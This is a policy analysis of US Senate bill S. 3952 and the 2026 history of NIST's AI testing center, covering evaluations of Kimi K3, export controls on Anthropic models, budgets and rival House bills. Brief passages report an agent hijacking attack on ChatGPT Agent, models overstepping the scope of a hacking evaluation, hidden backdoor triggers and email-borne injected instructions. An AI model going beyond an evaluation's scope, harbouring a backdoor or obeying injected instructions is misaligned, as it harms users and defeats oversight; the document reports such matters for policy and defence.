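The center published one result that was awkward for the administration, which is some evidence that its testers could report unwelcome findings. In 2025 it had found an American model that cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks.

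The most recent published evaluation appears to be UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It came out on July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. By then, the administration had reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

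The two institutes ran two main tests. In the first, models tried to write programs to exploit each of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

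The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to.

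The mock network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built for attackers to find, so the test can't show whether Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. The estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is also based only on the first test. Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights.

Tests like these can also miss hidden behavior. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A model with a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase could score normally on every benchmark above.

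### Flaws that developers fixed

The best-documented success involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. In 2025 the center's testers found two new security flaws in it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws "useless" to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do, and were able to take over another user's agent about half the time.

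OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own post. The case is strong evidence that outside testers can help. OpenAI's staff knew the product far better than the government but still misjudged the danger, because they looked at the flaws separately from the attack that made them useful.

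NIST reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after work by the center and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this cooperation as central to the company's mission. OpenAI has an obvious reason to publicize successes, and a developer that ignored a finding would have no reason to disclose it.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

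On June 12, 2026, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos has fewer safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

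Anthropic then added a safeguard against a jailbreak that it believed had worried the government. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic said the center's researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also admitted that the new filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

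This fix came after release, and the center helped check it, but the pressure came from a legal order. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) described a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments.

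Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but a request is harder to refuse when the same government has just shut down a rival's best product.

The episode undermines the claim that the government had no way to act on a dangerous model, but it also shows what can happen without a law on AI testing. Officials used a power designed for exports, and critics complained that the officials chose the "trusted" users unfairly and without explaining how. A company source told Reuters that the vulnerabilities behind the dispute were already known and patched. Without a public test report, outsiders can't check whether the government overreacted.

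### The agent incidents and the unpublished framework

The next month, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, evidence that AI agents could do harm without anyone intending it. Days later, on August 3, a White House official said that the administration had finalized voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The tests are part of the early-access framework that Trump ordered in June, which gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

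The White House declined to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

The White House has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it could safely publish the rest: which models qualify, how long the tests take, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the framework is demanding.

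Testing also carries risks. On August 3, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine hacking evaluation. The evaluation, which began on July 25, used simulated networks and involved models from OpenAI and another lab. OpenAI promised to work with national AI institutes and other developers to make such tests safer. Because testing whether a model can break out of a network gives it a chance to try, any law that required more testing would also need to require careful containment.

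### The September pact

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to:

- adopt "robust internal controls";
- work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls are working;
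- set up a committee of each company's board to review reports from internal and outside auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors might well report a rival's dangerous release, but they could also agree to keep quiet about a weakness they all share.

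The pact could still improve on current practice. An auditor inside a company can check things that a test of a finished model can't, such as whether staff read the alarms from the monitoring system. Directors who receive a written warning will also find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing. Some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so the pact may help mainly by applying them across the industry.

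Its weakness is that a company could hire a lenient auditor, and a bad report would have no automatic consequence. ABC News reported that by November 8 the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signers, said the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

### An auditor the developer doesn't choose

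The day before the signing, researchers Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a way to keep developers from choosing their own auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that safety claims about AI still depend on developers' own tests or on evaluators the developers select. It recommends creating a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accrediting auditors against minimum standards, paying for the system with industry fees, and letting the clearinghouse assign auditors.

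The last of these matters most. An auditor hired by the developer knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Under the proposal, the developer would pay into the system and the clearinghouse would send an accredited firm, so the developer could not punish that firm by hiring a friendlier one.

S. 3952 would encourage independent testers but would not accredit them or assign their work. The center could still work out which tests are reliable, and the clearinghouse would need that work done before anyone could hold auditors to minimum standards.

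The proposal's fee system is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Customers might notice its absence, but that would take time. The proposal also gives the testing to private firms, on the argument that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But a government clearinghouse would oversee those firms and assign their work, so political pressure could still affect the testing.

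### The case for keeping testing voluntary

The best argument for voluntary testing is that testers learn more from a company that wants to help. A law can force a developer to hand over a model, but it is much harder to force engineers to explain how the safeguards work, suggest where they might fail and answer questions. CyberScoop reported that the UK institute received prototypes of OpenAI's unreleased safeguards, along with models stripped of their protections. A company under a legal order might send only what the order required.

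This argument is strongest when the company and the testers want the same thing, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, where a security hole threatened OpenAI's own customers. Their interests are less aligned when fixing a problem would delay a major launch or make a model less useful. Companies sometimes accept such setbacks anyway. For example, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September pact.

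A voluntary system also lets the center replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step network attack, so the test no longer singled out a few unusually dangerous models. A law or regulation that named this attack as its threshold might soon have covered far more models than intended. But lawmakers could get the same benefit by requiring developers to submit models and letting the center choose the tests.

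Trump makes the broadest case. On the day of the pact, he promised to "never stifle" AI and said the race with China has no second place. He is concerned about licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. A slow or overcautious licensing office could delay useful products, and large companies could withstand the wait more easily than small ones.

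Congress could, however, make testing mandatory without requiring a license. It could require developers to submit their most capable models, allow a fixed number of days for tests and answer any serious finding in writing. The company would still decide whether to release the model. Trade secrets would remain a concern, but a law could protect them, as S. 3952 tries to do for material that companies volunteer.

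### The case for a legal duty

The most forceful opposing case after the September signing came from Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, who told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing AI's harms requires legal liability, regulation and changes to the race among developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. On this view, the problem lies in AI companies' incentives rather than in unusual irresponsibility. A company that delays a launch takes the loss itself, but a launch that goes wrong may harm other people, such as a power company's customers.

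A company can weaken voluntary testing without openly withdrawing from it. It could submit a model a day before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on. It could also submit one version and sell another, or receive the center's findings and change nothing. There is no public evidence that any of the center's five partners regularly does this, but the public would be unlikely to find out if one did.

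Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objects to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and points to the hacking incidents. His argument becomes stronger as models improve, because waiting for a company to cooperate is riskier when its model can do more damage. If a model can attack networks unaided, a single company's refusal could be enough to allow serious harm.

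Supporters of the voluntary system can reasonably reply that an American law would not have stopped Kimi K3. When the government lifted the controls on Anthropic, Isaac Harris of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute similarly asked how it would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. A requirement that applied only to American developers could even push some users toward those models.

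But this is a better argument against long delays than against testing. The most capable models in the center's comparisons were American, so testing American models would usually give the earliest warning of what attackers will be able to do. If that warning comes eight months before an open-weight model catches up, defenders have that long to repair their systems. A short mandatory test would preserve this head start, even though it could not stop the Chinese release.

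On balance, the evidence favors a limited requirement that companies submit the most capable models for testing and respond to the findings. This would preserve most of the cooperation that made the ChatGPT Agent fix possible, and it would also cover companies that decline voluntary testing. S. 3952 would keep testing voluntary, while some rival bills would require tests or audits.

### Can a voluntary standard become compulsory?

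Some critics have the opposite worry, that the center's voluntary standards will not stay voluntary. Ted Cruz raised this concern in 2024. The bill's no-enforcement clause doesn't resolve it, because customers, courts and insurers can use the center's work without its permission.

Suppose the center publishes a test of whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in emails. A small company sells an agent without running the test, and a thief uses such an email to empty a customer's bank account. In court, the customer's lawyer could argue that a careful company would have run the test. The judge might not treat it as binding, but a jury could find it persuasive. The company's insurer might then refuse to cover untested agents, and large customers might demand a passing score. Within a few years the test could be compulsory in practice for anyone selling an agent, even though Congress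 never voted to require it.

The September accord gives this worry some support. Its signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", so their voluntary promises could become the basis for rules that also bind competitors who never signed the accord.

Yet courts and insurers would have to judge AI products even if the center published nothing. They would rely on expert witnesses, private certificates or the habits of the largest companies, which might be worse guides than a test NIST had checked in public. And buyers who adopt a standard because they find it useful can drop it if the test is bad, without waiting for a change in the law, as they might have to if officials had imposed it.

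The danger is greatest for small developers, which have the least money for testing and the fewest staff to send to standards meetings. The center could reduce this danger by stating which products each test is meant for and what the test can't show. A court would then have less reason to blame the maker of a simple scheduling assistant for skipping a test designed for a model that can attack a power grid.

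## Would the bill give the center money, staff and independence?

S. 3952 would give the center no money, some help with hiring and very little independence. Between April and November 2026, the center lost two directors, stopped publishing many of its findings, took a new name and began reporting informally to the White House. The new name is the only one of these changes that the bill would clearly have prevented.

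### What the center has to spend

For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress allowed the center "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. The administration could therefore have spent less. Congress set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole.

The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. The loan covered two years, so the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million.

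The administration requested $28 million for the center for fiscal 2027, up from $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million, and House appropriators proposed slightly less than that for the laboratories. The bill would require the center to coordinate its work with those laboratories, so the center could gain testers while the laboratories lose some of the measurement scientists who help them. The presentation gives no House figure for the center, and Congress had not settled the budget at the time.

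S. 3952 would not change any of these figures. If it authorized a sum, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but appropriators would have an official estimate of what the work would cost. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One advantage of leaving the sum out is that appropriators would have no ceiling.

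The bill would also add work. The center would have to write a toolkit for cyber incidents and hold regular meetings, while NIST would have to run a consortium and normally pay the national laboratories for their help. Without more money, these duties would compete with model testing for funds.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), 26 organizations, including universities, safety groups and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center, without naming a figure. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked for more money for the center, according to ABC News.

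### What would the job cost?

The Institute for Progress made the most detailed public estimate of what it would cost the center to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. A "limited" center would need $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but could not organize hackathons or work with the Pentagon's research agency. An "equipped" center, able to do everything in the plan, would need $84 million.

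| Budget or estimate | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Center's 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 |
| Center's 2026 budget with the loan | About 15 |
| Estimate for a limited center | 26 |
| Administration's 2027 request | 28 |
| UK AI Security Institute, from the Associated Press's comparison | About 80 |
| Estimate for an equipped center | 84 |

Most of the cost is for staff. The institute assumes that each technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, the center's whole 2026 appropriation would pay for 28 experts and leave nothing for computers. The largest item in the $84 million is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million.

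The estimate could be too high or too low. The institute signed the April letter asking for more money, and it based its staffing figures partly on the UK institute, so the similarity between its total and the British budget is not independent evidence. But the estimate may be too low because it assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems unlikely, since several models had already completed the 32-step network attack by July. If new models keep outgrowing the tests, the center will have to keep paying to build harder ones.

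Comparisons with Britain vary because people count different things. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the center gets about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the center's. These figures are roughly consistent, because the Associated Press leaves out the loan and Transformer includes it. The Software & Information Industry Association claims the institute has ten times the money, which is a little high by either measure. It also claims the institute has ten times the staff, which is harder to explain because Transformer puts the ratio at just over three to one.

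The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That is a poor target because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it.

Britain's spending on its institute seems to produce results. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the center. This is only a rough measure, since a developer may leave out some of what testers tell it.

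### Fifteen more experts

Section 302 would raise the number of "critical technical experts" NIST can employ on special terms from 15 to 30. It would also extend the power to hire them until December 30, 2035. That power now expires five years after Congress created it, apparently in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. If so, it would expire in August 2027, and the extension may matter more than the extra positions.

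The limit covers all of NIST, and the bill would not reserve any places for the center, so a NIST director could give all fifteen new places to staff in other fields, such as quantum physics. If the center got all fifteen, they would cost over $5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, more than half of the 2026 appropriation.

Pay is another obstacle to hiring. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at about $195,000 in 2025, and the Institute for Progress argues that the center would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with AI companies. It points to other federal hiring powers that allow higher pay. In the House, Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts at the center, but withdrew it after acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

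The center has attracted strong people anyway. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the best in Washington. But it has too few such people, and some have left.

Putting the center into law could help it recruit, because a researcher thinking of leaving a company would know that a Commerce secretary could not simply close the center. But recruits also care whether they will be able to do the job and publish the results, and the bill does not assure them of either.

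### The dispute over privately funded fellows

Section 303 addresses a concern about who pays staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying, through a nonprofit, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw a wealthy donor with strong views on AI's dangers buying influence over policy. The Senate Commerce Committee added the rule on fellows nine months later. It published no explanation, so the link to Politico's report is likely but not certain. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which favors a stronger center.

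Under the rule, fellows and agency heads would certify that the fellows will not perform "inherently governmental functions". For example, a fellow could test a new model and write up the results, but could not decide for the government what the center's agreement with the developer says. The agency would have 30 days to send each certificate to the White House budget office and the committees that oversee the work. The yearly audits would cover what the fellows did and who paid them.

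Supporters of such limits can argue that people tend to share the outlook of whoever pays them, even without instructions. A fellow whose salary comes from a foundation worried about extinction might look harder for signs of that risk than for fraud. A fellow paid by an AI company might judge its models too leniently. Even if the work is excellent, a developer that got a bad result could blame the tester's funder, and the public would have reason to wonder whether the developer was right.

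The argument for fellowships is that the government needs expertise it cannot afford. With $10 million, the center can hire few people who could earn several times a federal salary at an AI developer. A fellowship lets a researcher spend a year or two in government without losing much income, and the agency still chooses the fellow's tasks. If Congress discourages private funding without replacing it, the center may rely more on technical advice from the companies it tests.

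Disclosure is a reasonable compromise. The audits would provide it to Congress, though the bill would not require anyone to publish them. The certificates would add less, since the law already reserves governmental functions for federal employees. The certificates would also cover far more people than the dispute was about, because contractors count as fellows. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories, so the scientists at those labs are not federal employees. A literal reading of the rule would require the energy secretary to sign a certificate for each weapons scientist at Los Alamos who helped test a model under the bill.

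The sponsors could fix this by limiting the rule to people paid by someone other than the government or its contractors. The rule would still not cover federal employees who own shares in an AI company, because they are not fellows under the bill, but other ethics laws cover that kind of conflict.

### Two directors, then none

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because the administration was hostile toward Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gives a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, citing sources who said the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

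Chris Fall, a career science official, replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at the nonprofit MITRE, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In June, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer found that the center's testing had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

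Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than three weeks, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the center still did not have one on November 8, nearly four months later.

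### The pause in publishing

In June, the administration also told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order gave the National Security Agency, which works in secret, much of the responsibility for assessing models' hacking abilities.

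During the pause, the center still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Both models are foreign, so the administration may have been more concerned about reports on American ones. It has not published its reasons.

The first objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who on June 30 asked two senior White House officials to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that publishing the findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together.

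Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, sent a sharper letter on August 13. Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports. He also complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, though Trump's own plan called for that work. He asked for answers by September 1.

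There is a serious argument for removing details from particular reports. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, for example, may help attackers choose their tools, especially if anyone can download the model. But that risk is not a reason for the center to stop telling the public how well models resist misuse, or how often they repeat Communist Party talking points.

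### A new name and a new place to report

By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and NIST has adopted it more widely. The agency's long-standing web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The center's page lists the same six tasks that Lutnick gave it in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one doesn't seem to have changed the center's official work.

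Early that month Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Reuters then reported that officials from the center would move to the White House. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, gave the Associated Press a slightly different account. They said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so the details remain uncertain.

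### Would the bill have prevented any of this?

The table compares these events with the text in the U.S. Senate print.

| When in 2026 | Event | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| April | The administration drops a new director within days | No: it sets no term or rule for appointing a director |
| May | The Commerce Department removes details of testing agreements from its website | No: the agreements could stay private |
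| June | The administration restricts Anthropic's models with little input from the center | No: officials would not have to consult the center |
| June | Officials pause public reports | No: the center would not have to publish test results |
| July | The director resigns and NIST's head fills in | No: the center would not need its own director |
| By October | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Yes: the bill fixes the name |
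| By November | Staff answer informally to a White House office | Mostly not: it keeps the center in NIST but does not bar outside instructions |

The bill gives its main duties to the director of NIST, so Raman could leave the center's director post empty and run the center himself for years without breaking the law. The sponsors could instead create a separate post with a fixed term and technical qualifications, and require the Commerce secretary to give Congress a written reason for removing anyone from it. This would not have kept Burns in the job if the White House was determined to remove him, but Congress would have received an official explanation. Stronger protection against removal might not survive in court, given recent Supreme Court decisions on the independence of federal agencies.

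The gap on publishing would be easier to close. Congress could require the center to publish its evaluations of models already on the market, leaving out classified material and companies' secrets. It could also require officials who want to withhold a whole report to explain why to the oversight committees in private. The administration could still keep dangerous details from the public, but it could no longer withhold a report without telling Congress.

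The bill would have done little to help answer Khanna's questions either, because the yearly report to Congress it requires would cover only the consortium. It would give members of Congress a stronger basis for asking about the center's duties, but those duties would not include publishing results on particular models.

The bill would give the center a little protection from White House control. The center would have to be "within the Institute", so a president could not formally transfer it to the White House without a new law. The confidentiality clause might also help because, read literally, it would bar White House staff from seeing a developer's secrets without the developer's consent. But the center's staff could still take instructions from the White House about which models to test, when to test them and what to leave out of a report.

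Transformer argues that putting the center into law would help protect it from political influence and from a hostile administration that wanted to abolish it. S. 3952 would protect the center much more against abolition than against political influence. In 2026, the administration interfered with the center but did not try to abolish it.

### The case for being close to the White House

Some people told the Associated Press that the center might gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's staff. The June dispute over Anthropic gives this view some support. The center had tested the technology, but people outside it decided what to do. If the center's director had taken part, the decision might have rested more on evidence about the models.

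The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the country's communications intelligence agency. Transformer reports that the institute appears to have more influence across government than the center, although neither has the power to regulate. Developers still include the institute's findings in their published documents, despite its ties to the prime minister.

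The argument about money is weaker. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and the administration had already asked for a much larger budget before the center's officials began reporting to the White House. The president's staff could still help by asking Congress for more in 2028 or by pressing the Commerce Department to move money within NIST. Even a modest transfer would make a difference, because the appropriation and the loan for 2026 were both small.

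Critics told the Associated Press that officials could change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Officials could also favor some developers over others, because the administration has been friendlier to some than to others. A company out of favor might hesitate to give the center an unreleased model if it thought a White House office would hear about every flaw, and it could stop sharing models because testing is voluntary.

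The center could have access to the president's advisers without taking orders from them about its results. For example, its director could brief the White House on a dangerous model and then publish the findings without the secrets. S. 3952 would allow this, but it would also allow the White House to block the report after hearing the briefing.

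## Which other bills would put the center into law, and can this one still pass?

S. 3952 probably won't pass before it lapses on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends. A House bill to put the center into law has gone further, winning unanimous committee approval in June. Some lawmakers, including one of S. 3952's sponsors, have turned to proposals that would make audits or tests compulsory for the most advanced developers.

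### Obernolte's House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026. Its four original cosponsors include Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later.

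The bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. This would be the center's fourth name, and it would bring back the abbreviation CAISI.

Obernolte's House bill is mainly about national security, while S. 3952 is mainly about voluntary best practices. The House bill would require the center to evaluate advanced systems from American developers and from those in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The center would also have to set up a process for developers outside those four countries to sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified testing. The bill would therefore require much of the work the center already does, which S. 3952 would not clearly do.

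The center would have 180 days to define which systems these duties cover, based on capabilities that matter for national or economic security. It could update the definition as models improve, without going back to Congress.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Roll Call reported that he told the committee nobody could yet say how much the center needed, and that the answer should be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the funding should perhaps be higher than even the amendments proposed. He also warned against authorizing the center in a way that would hurt the bill's chances.

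As it stands, the bill would authorize less than the $28 million the administration requested for 2027. Democrat Zoe Lofgren withdrew another amendment on funding and the "reimbursement of loans", presumably meaning the center's $10 million technology loan.

### How the two bills compare

The table compares S. 3952 with the replacement text that Obernolte offered at the meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

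| Subject | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices | Measure AI risks, help share information about them and support US leadership |
| Testing | Assess systems using public or volunteered information | Evaluate American and adversary systems; offer voluntary testing agreements |
| Power over companies | No new enforcement power | No regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power |
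| Head of the center | No post created | Commerce secretary must appoint a qualified director within 3 months |
| Test results | No duty to publish | Director may publish |
| Companies' information | Only the company and the center may see confidential material | No publication without consent; no government may use it to regulate the company |
| Money | No sum | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
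| Special hires | NIST's limit rises from 15 to 30 | Up to 15 for the center |
| Yearly report | Contributions of the consortium's members | Budget, goals, staffing gaps, foreign competition and emerging capabilities |
| End date | None for the center | 5 years after enactment |
| Other programs | Testbeds, alliances, datasets and prizes | Optional study of moving the center out of NIST |

The committee then adopted three amendments. According to House Science Committee records, they cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The last is a significant addition because S. 3952 does not mention AI that helps build its successors.

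The House bill would do more to protect the center's influence. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council, though the president could still ignore the center's advice. Such a law would have given the center a better claim to be consulted in June, when officials restricted Anthropic's models with little input from the center's testers.

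Obernolte's text would also make it easier for the center to warn other agencies. On a cautious reading, S. 3952 would stop the center from telling the Department of Homeland Security which unreleased model can attack the electricity grid. Obernolte's text forbids making a company's information public without the company's consent, but it does not forbid sharing that information within the government.

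In return, developers would get broad legal protection. No federal, state, local or tribal government could regulate a company's related activities using information the company had given the center. This should make companies more candid, but it could also complicate a state's case, even one built on the state's own evidence, if the company argued that the evidence overlapped with what it had told the center.

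The House bill would let the Commerce secretary pay special hires more than the ordinary federal scale allows, up to the vice president's salary, but would allow only fifteen of them. The limit applies to appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the power to appoint the center's ordinary staff. Read literally, it would cap all of these appointments at fifteen. Obernolte can't want that, since he tried to lift the cap even on experts.

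The bill also has smaller errors. It gives duties to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", a post that doesn't exist (NIST's director is the under secretary for standards and technology). Its entry for the law's table of contents still uses the center's 2025 name. If the bill became law this December, the center's legal basis would expire in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

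The five-year limit is the House bill's biggest weakness as a way to make the center permanent. The center's charter would expire if a future Congress did nothing, whereas under S. 3952 Congress would have to pass a law to abolish the center. A deadline forces lawmakers to reconsider an agency in a field that changes quickly, but researchers deciding whether to leave a company for the government may prefer the Senate version because it sets no end date.

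Obernolte also worked with Democrat Ted Lieu on H.R. 8516, an April bill. The bill's first title opens with a section on the center, according to the U.S. Congress text.

### The bargain over state laws

On June 4, before introducing H.R. 9363, Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a much more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would charter the center, impose new duties on large developers, and preempt (override) some state AI laws for three years.

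Under the draft, developers would get relief from differing state rules, people worried about catastrophic risks would get federal requirements, and the center would get a legal basis. FedScoop reported that the draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal 2027 through 2029, five times the amount in H.R. 9363.

The draft would also have had the center certify the independent organizations that audit AI companies. According to a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, those organizations would have reported their audits to the center. Developers would then have had reason to see the center as part of their regulator and to be less open with it.

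According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defined these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies that broke the safety requirements could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

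The preemption covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

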